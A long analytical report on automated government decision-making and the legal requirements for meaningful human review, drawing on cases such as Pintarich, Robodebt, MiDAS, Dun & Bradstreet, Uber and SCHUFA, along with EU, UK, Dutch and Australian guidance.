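By mid-2026, outsiders had little evidence for judging the model. In a June letter published by the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026), members of Congress asked CMS how many requests the companies had affirmed, refused and dismissed, and how many people had appealed. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* uses claims from 2019 to 2025, so it describes the spending at stake, not the model's results. Virtix Health, one of the companies, announced in *WISeR Model* (2026) that providers with an average affirmation rate of at least 80% had received notice of a one-year exemption on 1 June, but the rate for all providers would be more useful for judging the model.

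The model's legal future is also uncertain. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit body, concluded in May that CMS should have sent its notice to Congress as a rule, in an opinion that Congress.wiki (2026) reproduces from the Senate record. By July, a resolution to overturn the notice was on the Senate calendar, according to HCC Buddy's *Medicare's WISeR AI prior-auth model still binds your claims* (2026).

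In the penalty case, this design would let software accept the café owner's excuse but not reject it. It would also require a person to impose every penalty, including those on people who offer no excuse. If 400,000 returns arrive late and an official spends three minutes on each, the work would take 20,000 hours. A tax office would be tempted to have officials approve penalties in batches, or to let the software accept almost any excuse.

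The second option can also harm people, because some approvals will be wrong. Suppose the software accepts every letter that mentions a hospital, and an audit a year later finds that the café owner left hospital before the deadline. She could then owe the £100 with interest, when she no longer has the money or the papers to argue her case. The sums are much larger with benefits. A US household that receives too much food aid generally has to repay it even if the agency made the mistake, and by then it will have spent the money on food. Wrong approvals can also harm other people, such as the customers of an unsafe restaurant that the software licensed. Finland's exception for granted claims partly addresses this, because it does not apply when the claim concerns another party.

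A law could meet this objection by making approvals harder to take back, without requiring a person to check each one. German administrative law already limits the withdrawal of benefits granted unlawfully to people who relied on them in good faith, typically by spending the money. If the agency had to pay for its software's mistakes in such cases, it would also have a reason to test approvals as carefully as refusals.

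### When a computer's output is an official's decision

The Australian tax office sent Joseph Pintarich a favourable letter that it later disowned. In November 2014 he owed about A$1.16 million, of which roughly $335,000 was interest for late payment, and his accountant asked the office to waive the interest. An officer entered some details into a template for bulk letters and had the letter sent without reading it. The letter said the office would accept $839,115.43, including interest, by 30 January 2015. Pintarich showed it to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office then said it had never made a decision about the interest, and in 2016 it waived only a very small part.

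In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three judges of the Federal Court of Australia ruled for the tax office. They agreed with Pintarich about the natural meaning of the letter, but held that a decision generally requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it in an outward act. The officer had not reached a conclusion about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed he lacked authority to waive so much.

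Justice Kerr dissented, writing that the "legal conception of what constitutes a decision cannot be static". He would have asked whether the officer's conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. He also noted that the bank had relied on the letter. The majority thought such mix-ups would be rare, but he doubted this because agencies now automate so much. Legalwise Seminars' *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* reports that an attempt to take the case to the High Court failed.

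Kerr's approach is fairer to the people who receive letters, because they cannot know what an officer was thinking. The majority had reason for caution, since nobody had applied the statutory test for waiving interest. But the officer could most easily have prevented the mistake, by reading the letter. Because the case involved an officer using a template, it did not settle the status of a decision that software makes alone.

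If every decision needed a mental process, software could not validly impose a penalty either, and the café owner might argue that her penalty did not exist. Australian statutes avoid this problem by treating a computer's output as the decision of a named official, as in Kerr's example, section 66 of the Business Names Registration Act 2011. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), which advises agencies on drafting instructions for legislation, says that a system needs express legislative authority to make an administrative decision under a statute. The authorising provision must name the person with ultimate responsibility, usually a minister or agency head. The Office's earlier guidance (2025) also says that the provision should list the powers the computer may use, and that the explanatory material should justify automating them.

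In a similar dispute in the UK, taxpayers claimed that late-filing penalty notices sent by computer were invalid because the law gave the task to an officer. Section 103 of the Finance Act 2020 allows the tax authority to do an officer's work by computer, and it applies retrospectively. This settles who legally issues the penalty, but it does not ensure that anyone considers the broken hip. The Australian guidance lists whether someone has made "reasonable efforts" as a matter of judgment, and "reasonable excuse" is very similar. The guidance does not forbid automating such a decision, but an agency that wants to do so should seek advice from the Attorney-General's Department before drafting starts.

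Australia has since gone further with a 2026 bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for disabled people. The bill lets computers make "evaluative determinations". iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the definition covers exercising discretion, making an evaluative judgment and forming a state of mind. The inclusion of forming a state of mind appears to respond directly to *Pintarich*. The bill is almost the opposite of the German rule, because it authorises software to exercise discretion and the German rule does not allow this.

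The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) says that the NDIS amendment bill includes protections and requirements for automation. The department's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) gives claims and payments as examples of automation, and describes an amendment requiring the scheme's agency to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) objects that the bill would also allow software to decide a person's support needs, and that it does not specify what the required guidance must contain. Both descriptions can be accurate, since the government may use only part of the power it asks for, but a later minister could use the rest. The university's Human Technology Institute (2026) also told a Senate committee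 that the bill contained hidden limits on review. The bill passed in August, according to Weisenberger's *Robodebt encore?* (2026).

An aged care tool had already shown the danger. From November 2025, human assessors collected information about older people, and software used it to set their funding level. The assessors could not override the result, even when people whose health had declined came out with less support. iTnews reports 834 requests for internal review. These people had not necessarily been refused care, so a rule that required a person to decide only outright refusals might have missed them. The Senate passed a bill to let assessors override the tool, and the government later introduced its own fix. The government's fix applies only to "clearly incorrect" results, according to Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026).

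Chaney, an independent, introduced her own bill on 7 September to require human oversight and override for high-risk decisions across government. The bill would also generally prevent the automation of discretionary judgments, with exceptions, according to *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a machine-written summary on the parliamentary tracking site OPAX. That limit would bring Australia closer to Germany and Finland. The bill was still before the lower house in early November, according to Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*.

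The government is preparing its own framework. Its public consultation ended in January 2025, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025), but Tin Tức reports that the government had still not announced a date for a draft. Under privacy law, a narrower duty to disclose automated decisions starts on 10 December 2026, according to MinterEllison's *OAIC seeks feedback on automated decision-making* (2026).

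## Human review after an automated decision

One alternative to a ban is a law that lets software decide but gives people a way to correct the result. They typically get notice of the decision, the reasons for it, a chance to respond and reconsideration by a human. An official examines the case only if somebody objects.

The main argument for human review after an automated decision is that it saves time. Suppose a benefits office receives 100,000 claims a year and has enough staff to spend 20 minutes on each. If software decides the 90,000 clearest claims, those claimants can have an answer the same day, and staff can spend more than three hours on each of the remaining 10,000. The review may also be better, because a person who objects usually says what is wrong and may attach the missing payslip, while an official who approves a refusal every 48 seconds has only the file. But people can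 only object if they know about the decision and understand it, and they have to live with its effects while they wait for the review.

### The right to a human response

Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives people the right to be heard by a human and to contest an automated decision. The legal scholar Margot Kaminski, quoted in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), calls these rights a version of "algorithmic due process". Article 22(3) sets no deadline for the human's answer and does not suspend the decision in the meantime. Benefits claimants usually cannot rely on it, because it does not cover decisions authorised by law.

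The UK's Article 22C covers that claimant directly. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* sets no deadline for providing the article's safeguards, though ministers can add one by regulation. Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new rules do not apply to decisions taken before 5 February 2026.

The Act is stricter in one respect when the police set these safeguards aside. It then requires a reconsideration with meaningful human involvement, even if the person never objects. Article 22C requires only "human intervention", and only for people who seek it. A council could try to satisfy it by having an employee read the complaint and confirm the computer's answer, although a court might expect more.

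### What an explanation must contain

People can hardly contest a decision without knowing how the agency reached it. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a Court of Justice case, concerned what information they may ask for. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her credit as too poor. Dun & Bradstreet, which produced the assessment, disclosed a score to her that showed very good credit and said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

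An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought CK needed her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer. The Court of Justice instead held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, part of the right of access to personal data, gives people a genuine right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. A complex formula or a description of every step is not enough, because most people could not understand it. The company must give a concise and intelligible explanation, however complicated its system is.

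The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell someone how far different personal data would have changed the result. A benefits office might write, "We would have approved your claim if our records had shown you living here since March." The claimant could then produce a lease. This kind of explanation helps people find factual errors, but it is little help in finding an unlawful rule because it doesn't address whether the rule is valid. The requirement to describe the principles actually applied is more useful for that, and it should also rule out reasons that a language model made up afterwards.

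Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrets limited what it had to disclose. Austrian law generally denied access to data if disclosure would compromise a trade secret, but the Court held that a country cannot decide every case in advance. The company must give the allegedly secret information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, such as the scores on the expert's list. It prevents a company from deciding alone what it can keep secret, but someone must pursue the case. An Austrian court had already ruled in CK's favour in October 2019, more than five years before the Court of Justice explained what information she was entitled to.

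The judgment matters for agencies because Article 15(1)(h), as worded, applies whichever exception permits the automated decision. A claimant can therefore request an explanation even when Article 22(3) does not apply, unless a law validly restricts that right. An agency normally has a month to answer and can take two more months for complex requests. In Germany, claimants usually have one month to object to an official decision, so they may have to object before they learn the reasons. UK law keeps a similar right of access, but the Court's 2025 judgment does not bind British courts.

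### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR's right to an explanation applies only when software alone made the decision, which is one reason many scholars doubted its value. Under *Article 86* of the EU AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the right to an explanation extends to decisions that an organisation takes on the basis of output from most of the high-risk AI systems listed in Annex III, even if software did not decide alone. Annex III includes systems that assess eligibility for essential public benefits. An affected person can ask what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

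An applicant keeps the right to an explanation under Article 86 even when an official signs the refusal, but the article doesn't provide a new hearing or a second decision-maker. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) points out that the duty falls on the deployer, the organisation using the system, and proposes that developers supply standard information from which the deployer can build its explanation. An agency whose contract doesn't secure this information could struggle to comply. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) uses credit scoring to argue that methods for generating explanations are inadequate and that the legal term "explanation" should be read broadly. Even a technically good account of a model may fall short, because an agency has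 to show why the law permits its refusal, and a list of influential variables does not do that.

The application date of Article 86 is confusing. It was originally 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus, an amending law that the EU adopted in July 2026 separately from the proposed changes to the GDPR, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III for Annex III systems until 2 December 2027. The official text on EUR-Lex does not postpone Article 86, which is in another chapter. The law firm Steptoe, in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, also says that obligations the amendments do not address keep their dates. Yet *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that the right's practical reach follows the later timetable. The likely reason is that the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in a postponed section.

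Article 86 has therefore formally applied since August 2026, but an applicant who relies on it before December 2027 can expect the agency to argue that no Annex III system is legally high-risk yet. The wait could be longer for older systems, because a public authority may have until 2 August 2030 to comply if its system was already in use before the high-risk rules apply and the design does not change significantly. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) also gives this date.

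### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The software compared information from claimants and employers and treated mismatches as possible fraud. One method spread a worker's earnings evenly over three months, so someone who earned $6,000 in the first half of that period and then lost their job could appear to have been working while claiming benefits.

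MiDAS sent such people a questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether they had intentionally provided false information. If they did not answer within ten days, the software could find them guilty of fraud without an official looking at the case. The agency then demanded the benefits back with interest and a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds. Many questionnaires and decisions went to online accounts that people had stopped checking when their benefits ended, so the 30-day appeal period could pass before they knew of the accusation.

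The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. Software alone had made 40,195 of them, and 85% were wrong. Staff had played some part in another 22,589, of which 44% were wrong, still a terrible rate for accusations of fraud. In total, roughly 44,000 findings were mistaken. The better-known error rate of 93% comes from an earlier review of about 22,000 cases. The lower error rate with staff suggests that earlier human review helped, although staff may have received different kinds of cases.

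Individual appeals did not stop the system. Claimants and a union sued in federal court in April 2015, and the US Department of Labor also pressed the state. The agency ended fully automated fraud findings later that year, and in a 2017 settlement it agreed to review cases and make refunds. The Michigan Supreme Court did not confirm until 2022 that victims could seek damages from the state, which then agreed to pay $20 million.

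### Australia's Robodebt

An Australian scheme to recover welfare payments, commonly called Robodebt, used a similar calculation on a much larger scale from 2016 to 2019. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures were annual, so the software divided them by 26. Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging would give her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, so she would seem to have hidden earnings while on benefits.

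Before the scheme, staff investigated such mismatches and could ask employers for pay records. Under Robodebt, the government instead sent letters asking people to check their income online. The early letters did not properly explain the averaging, and some went to old addresses. If a person did not reply or could not find payslips from as early as 2010, the software could calculate a debt from the average. In practice, people had to prove that they did not owe money, although the law required the government to establish the debt.

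Deanna Amato learned of her alleged debt of about A$2,750 when the government took her tax refund. After she sued, the department obtained her pay records and the debt fell to less than A$2. In November 2019 the government agreed to court orders declaring her debt invalid, and stopped raising debts from income averages alone. The Federal Court later put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from roughly 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this.

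The welfare tribunal could have provided a much earlier warning. In 2017 one of its members, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that averaging did not prove a debt. The department accepted the results for the people concerned and did not appeal, so no higher body ruled on the method, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. The software kept making the same mistake for more than two years after human review had reached the right answer. A royal commission, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, criticised the government for continuing the scheme despite such rulings.

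Article 86 of the AI Act might not have helped Robodebt's victims. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its output, and a recital excludes software that only executes rules written by people. Robodebt's averaging, which divided annual income by 26, would probably not qualify. The GDPR has no such limit, and an honest explanation under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* would have had to mention the averaging.

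### Idaho's care budgets

In Idaho, software set annual Medicaid budgets for the care of adults with developmental disabilities. The state changed its formula in 2011, and many budgets fell. The state sent people letters that listed the new amount but did not adequately explain the cut. When they asked how the formula worked, the state called it a trade secret.

The American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho brought a class action, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, in January 2012. The class had about 4,000 members. A federal judge blocked cuts in 2012 because the notices were inadequate, and an appeals court largely upheld his orders in 2015. In 2016 he ruled that the formula itself violated the constitutional right to due process. The state had built it from a small set of old data after discarding most records as incomplete or unreliable, and had not kept testing whether it produced adequate budgets.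 The case produced no count of wrong budgets comparable to Michigan's, because the judge examined whether the formula was reliable enough to use at all. A settlement approved in 2017 required the state to develop a new tool.

The judge also found that many participants could not manage an appeal without help, and held that the state had to ensure they had a suitable representative. A successful hearing could raise one person's budget, but it would leave the formula in place for everyone else.

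### When later review is enough

Most people do not appeal. Medicare Advantage, the part of Medicare that private insurers run, has unusually good data on appeals, though the data are not limited to automated decisions. KFF, a health-policy research group, found that patients or doctors appealed only 11.7% of refused requests for prior authorisation in 2023. Insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the refusals they reconsidered. This does not mean that most refusals were wrong, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. But if people who were wrongly refused appealed at the same 11.7% rate and all of them won, 883 of every 1,000 wrongful refusals would still stand.

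An agency could partly compensate by having staff review a random sample of uncontested decisions and by reopening similar cases when one appeal exposes a fault. Reopening similar cases could have spared hundreds of thousands of people in Robodebt. The agency should also have to prove a debt or an accusation with its own evidence. Michigan and Australia both gave people a chance to respond before the decision, but then treated silence as evidence. An official handling one of these files could at least have noticed that it contained no proof.

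US constitutional law distinguishes between review before and after a loss. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing before a state ended welfare payments, because an eligible recipient might have nothing to live on while waiting. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a full hearing. The Court weighed the person's interest, the risk of error, the value of more procedure, and the cost to the government. It thought disability benefits depended less on financial need than welfare did, and more on medical records, though it acknowledged that a recipient could wait over a year for a decision after a hearing. The test suits automated decisions quite well. An agency that wants to postpone human review should be able to show a low error rate, which Michigan could not do with a rate of 85%.

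Suspending a decision during a review helps most when the decision takes away something the person already has. A SNAP household that requests a hearing before a cut takes effect can usually keep its existing benefits during its current approval period, although it must repay the difference if it loses. In Germany, an objection generally suspends an official decision, but not a demand for taxes or other public charges. Suspension would have kept Amato's tax refund in her account. Suspension doesn't help a new applicant, who has no payment to continue and needs a quick decision or provisional support. It can also endanger others, for example if a restaurant with a serious hygiene problem stays open during an appeal.

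A suspension that people must request has the same weakness as an appeal. Michigan's claimants could not ask the agency to delay collecting a debt they had never heard of. For fraud findings and cuts to essential support, it is safer to delay the decision's effect until an official has examined the evidence. That is close to requiring human review from the start, and it gives up much of the saving from automation. Later review is a better substitute where mistakes are easy for the person to recognise and easy to reverse, such as a wrongly calculated parking fee that the council does not collect during a dispute.

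The promised extra time for difficult cases also depends on what the agency does with its savings. Michigan cut several hundred jobs at its unemployment agency around the time it introduced MiDAS. The cases left for humans may also come disproportionately from some groups. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) analyse a related design in which officials see the AI's prediction only when the model is confident and otherwise decide unaided. Their examples are hypothetical, but they warn that models are often less certain about under-represented groups, whose members would then face manual review and longer waits more often. They argue that this could be unlawful discrimination in the UK. An agency that keeps its staff for difficult cases should therefore check who is waiting for review and for how long.

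## How to tell whether a human really decided

The signature on a refusal letter doesn't show whether an official studied the refusal for an hour or approved it in 48 seconds. The EU's ban on solely automated decisions and the UK's safeguards may apply in the second case but not the first, so regulators and courts need a way to tell the two apart. Article 22 of the GDPR does not provide one. Regulators have tried to fill the gap with guidance, but most of it does not bind the courts.

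### What regulators ask for

The European data protection authorities adopted their guidelines on automated decisions in October 2017 and revised them in February 2018. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which replaced their working party, endorsed them that May (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). The guidelines require oversight by someone with authority and competence. This oversight must be more than a token gesture and take account of all the relevant data. The organisation should also record in its impact assessment how far people are involved and at what stage.

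*Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), contains questions for the people who design a review and for the "assessors" who carry it out. The questions cover the assessor's judgment, the design of the screen, the working process and the management of the system. The authority thinks a decision could still count as solely automated if assessors have no room to consider anything beyond the software's data. It published the final version on 23 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

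In the UK, Article 22A makes meaningful human involvement the statutory test, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* does not define "meaningful". It requires anyone applying the test to consider how far the decision relied on profiling, and it lets ministers specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement.

The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), lists five criteria in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The person should review the decision early enough to affect the outcome, be able to influence it, have the discretion and authority to alter it, understand the system's logic and limits, and consider the data and factors behind the decision. They should do this for every decision, because spot checks leave the unchecked decisions with no human involvement. The ICO also wants organisations to record what the person did.

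The ICO published these criteria as a draft on 31 March 2026 and closed its consultation on 29 May. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, the ICO planned to issue the final guidance in the summer, followed by a statutory code that courts must take into account but that is unlikely to take effect before 2027. In November, Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) still described the code as forthcoming. An agency should check whether the ICO has changed the criteria before relying on them.

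Under the draft, designing a system does not count as human involvement in a decision, because designers do their work long before any particular case arises. Entering data does not count either, because it leaves the decision to the software. But the ICO does treat an automatic outcome as a human decision when, for example, a machine rejects a payment card because the business decided in advance not to accept that type. An agency could argue that any fixed rule, such as an income limit, is likewise a human decision made when the limit was set. This would be hard to reconcile with the ICO's view of designers, and its examples of significant decisions include tax liabilities and penalties. The final guidance should still rule out the argument explicitly, because the averaging in Robodebt was also a fixed rule that people had chosen in advance.

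### Six conditions and the records that support them

The European, Dutch and British guidance supports six conditions that an auditor could check. Suppose a council's software recommends refusing a woman housing support because her address field is empty. She has left a violent partner and her address is protected. A protected address is one of the exceptions that the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens thinks an algorithm could misread. A housing officer must approve or reject the recommendation.

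The officer needs *authority to change the result*. A written delegation shows that he has it in law, and the software's settings show whether he can enter a different outcome, but he may still be unable to use that authority in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, advisers in Polish job centres could formally override a system that sorted unemployed people into categories. Heavy workloads, poor training, unclear guidelines and pressure from the organisation often prevented them from intervening effectively, according to *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, the law firm Simmons & Simmons' summary of work by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS). The best record of authority is therefore a log of past overrides that shows whether managers let them stand.

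*Competence* requires the officer to know the housing rules well enough to see that a missing address is not a ground for refusal, and the software well enough to suspect that it treats an empty field as a warning sign. A training certificate shows only that he attended. The council could learn more by putting files with known errors into the queue and recording how many he catches.

Some respondents to the Dutch consultation argued that meaningful intervention is impossible when an algorithm relies on incomprehensible data and processes, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making*. Nobody can check reasoning they cannot follow, but the housing officer can often check the result by reading the file and applying the rules himself. The objection is much stronger when the output is a prediction, such as a risk of future fraud, because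 no document in the file can confirm or refute it.

To check the result himself, the officer needs *access to the underlying evidence*. If his screen shows only "refuse: incomplete application", he cannot find out about the violent partner. The system should record which documents he opened and whether he contacted the applicant. A note that mentions a fact missing from the software's output is good evidence that somebody read the file. More contact is not always better, though, because the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that a request for further information can itself significantly affect the person who receives it.

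No regulator has set a minimum *time* per file, although the Dutch draft lists workload as part of meaningful intervention. The relevant records are the officer's daily caseload and the times he opened and closed each file. A short time does not prove rubber-stamping, because he may need only ten seconds to see that an applicant lives in another district. But if he closes 600 files a day and spends as long on a single applicant as on a family of seven with three sources of income, he is probably not reading the files.

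The officer also needs *freedom from penalties for disagreeing*. The ICO wrote in 2019 that reviewers must be confident that nobody will penalise them for an override, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). The Dutch draft gives an example of the opposite, a firm that assesses insurance claims and tells its assessors not to favour policyholders too often. An auditor would want to see performance targets, appraisal forms and instructions from managers. The officer also loses time whenever he disagrees if the approval screen lets him agree with one click but requires 200 words and a supervisor's consent to disagree. A council has good reasons to ask why an officer departed from a recommendation, including the risk of favouritism, but it could also ask for reasons in a sample of approvals.

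The last condition is *involvement before the decision takes effect*. The council can show this by comparing when the officer approved the decision with when the letter went out or the payment stopped. Provisional measures are harder to classify. If software suspends a payment on Monday and an officer confirms the suspension on Friday, the officer decided only whether to continue it. For someone without savings, a four-day suspension could easily be a significant effect.

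The Dutch authority applied the ban to provisional measures in a case against Uber. It fined the company about €825 million, partly because software had temporarily deactivated the accounts of drivers suspected of fraud, leaving them without income from Uber in the meantime, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber has appealed.

The authority also found that software had permanently deactivated some drivers with low ratings. According to Newsbeast's *Πρόστιμο 825 εκατ. ευρώ στην Uber για αυτοματοποιημένες διακοπές συνεργασίας με οδηγούς*, Uber denies ever automating permanent deactivations, and a spokesperson said its policies include human reviews. A log of who closed each account, when they closed it, and what information they had seen would be much better evidence than a policy, which only shows what should have happened.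 Uber had already lost a similar argument in 2023, when the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that it had not shown that the human role in certain deactivations was more than symbolic. Among other things, Uber had not explained its reviewers' qualifications. Two years earlier, a lower court had accepted Uber's account of the same reviews.

### A necessary human and a supervising human

All six conditions concern a person who takes part in each decision, a role Baum and Laux call a gate. They also describe a switch, a supervisor who can stop or change a process that otherwise runs by itself. A rule can secure either role without the other. Baum and Laux argue that Article 22 of the GDPR is naturally read as requiring a gate, while Article 14 of the AI Act requires a switch, meaning someone prepared and able to intervene.

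Suppose the council has 10,000 recommendations to process and 133 hours of staff time. Officers could spend 48 seconds on each file before signing it, or supervisors could study a random sample of 500 files for 16 minutes each before the council releases any results. Now suppose the software wrongly refuses the 2% of applicants who have protected addresses. The sample would contain about ten of them, so the supervisors would probably notice the pattern and could then correct all 200 refusals. Officers with 48 seconds per file might approve most of these refusals, because each one looks like an incomplete form.

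The sample is much worse at finding isolated mistakes. If a misplaced comma makes one applicant's income look ten times too high, a supervisor has only a one-in-20 chance of seeing her file, while an attentive officer might notice the comma even in 48 seconds.

Under the ICO's draft, the supervisors' sample would leave 9,500 decisions without human involvement, even if it prevented more wrongful refusals than the signatures did. Baum and Laux think well-run supervision may protect people better than giving a human a formal place in the decision chain, and they are probably right about faults that repeat across many files. But supervision does little for someone whose case is unlike any other, and the bans exist largely to protect such people.

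A legislature that wants both kinds of protection has to require both, preferably from different people, because someone who has to clear a queue is poorly placed to judge whether it should stop. Baum and Laux accept that one person may sometimes have to do both jobs, and they suggest adding a higher-level independent overseer who looks for patterns across decisions. That overseer needs the power to suspend the whole system, which the housing officer usually lacks. FedScoop's *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance*, an opinion piece on US agencies, argues that someone must have this power.

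### A visa officer in Canada and care assessors in Australia

In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023 FC 464), an applicant who had been refused a work permit challenged the immigration department's use of Chinook, a tool for processing applications in bulk. He argued that the decision rested on AI and that nobody had explained how reliable the tool was. The department says Chinook is a spreadsheet-based tool that displays information from its main database, contains no AI, and makes no decisions. The Federal Court accepted that AI had helped assemble the input, but found that a visa officer had made the decision. It therefore considered the use of AI irrelevant, asked only whether the decision was fair and reasonable, and upheld the refusal.

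This approach has important advantages. A court that examines the reasons can overturn a bad refusal however the officer reached it, and the applicant doesn't have to prove anything about the software. Applicants also cannot overturn a sound decision merely because a computer helped. But under its test, the court did not need to ask how long the officer had spent on the file, what Chinook displayed or left out, or which documents the officer had opened. Software can also supply plausible reasons, and Chinook offers officers standard wording for refusals. The officer may well have met all six conditions, but Canadian law did not require the department to show that.

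In Australia, aged care assessors interview each person and enter the answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool, and software then assigns one of eight ongoing funding levels for care at home. The assessors often had more evidence than the software used, but they reportedly could not change the level. Under the ICO's draft, a person who only enters data is not meaningfully involved, so a British version of the tool would probably count as solely automated despite the long interview.

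Kate Chaney says the government's later fix covers only "clearly incorrect" results. If so, assessors can override the software only in narrow circumstances, and it still sets the level in most cases. An assessor who believes someone belongs one level higher might struggle to call the result clearly incorrect, and the person would then have to ask for an internal review. To tell whether the new power is real, an outsider would need to know how often assessors use it and how often the department accepts their corrections.

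### Whether a detailed standard can work

Agencies and firms have asked for more detail. Respondents to the Dutch consultation wanted clearer definitions and practical examples, according to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025). In the UK, the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a government study in which 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs and only 2% reported no oversight. These figures are self-reported, and when most organisations say they check, a regulator can only tell real review from token review by asking for evidence. The ICO also notes that many organisations describe their systems as "decision support" and so treat them as outside the rules on automated decisions.

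The main argument against a detailed standard is that reviews differ too much. Five minutes would be far longer than most parking permits need, but far too short for deciding whether to take a child into care. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says its document is not a checklist, because not every question applies to every process. The EDPS did publish a checklist for the EU's institutions, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because a law can require all six conditions and leave open how much time or training each kind of case needs.

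A more serious worry is that documented review becomes a formality. If auditors count opened documents, officers will learn to open every document. If auditors want a written note, the agency will provide a template, or a language model will write a different note for each file. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) criticises the use of "human in the loop" as a reassuring label without evidence that the human has any effect. It draws on Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy and argues that policies requiring human oversight can legitimise flawed government algorithms. Detailed records could make this worse, because an agency with 10,000 neatly completed review forms has a better defence in court than one with 10,000 bare signatures.

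Agencies have a strong incentive to produce such forms, because the safeguards for automated decisions do not apply if a review counts as meaningful. EPIC, a US privacy group, warned in its comments on ICO draft guidance that rules limited to decisions without meaningful human involvement leave a massive loophole when a person acts solely on the system's conclusion. The loophole would matter less if people kept some rights, such as the right to an explanation of the software's role, whether or not the review counted as meaningful.

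Agencies can reduce the risk by relying on records that the work produces anyway. An officer can write "I considered all the evidence" without having done so, but it is harder to fake access logs, approval times and payment dates across thousands of files. Tests with planted errors are even harder to pass with paperwork alone, because the officer has to catch the error. These methods put staff under close surveillance, however, and a manager could use the same logs to demand faster approvals, which would undermine the review they were meant to prove. An agency should therefore give the logs to an auditor outside the officers' chain of command.

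In 2019, the ICO suggested that organisations flag reviewers who routinely agree with the software and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, according to Data Protection Report. Routine agreement alone proves little, because reviewers have little reason to disagree with accurate software. An auditor would have to reopen some of the approved files and see whether a careful officer reaches the same result.

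## Scores and selection before the decision

Even a careful officer with plenty of time can decide only the cases that reach her, and an earlier step may have left her little to decide. A score can make one outcome almost certain, and software can determine which people an official examines. The EU's highest court has ruled on the effect of scores in a case about a bank loan.

### A credit score that counted as a decision

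*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a Court of Justice of the European Union case that lawyers call the SCHUFA judgment, began when a lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private German credit agency. SCHUFA groups people with similar characteristics and uses each group's past behaviour to predict whether a member will repay. OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions about contracts.

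If SCHUFA was right, OQ could not get an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not have to explain an automated decision, because it had not taken one. The lender might have to explain its refusal but could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Hesse's data protection commissioner declined to order SCHUFA to disclose more. OQ challenged this in the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score was itself a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

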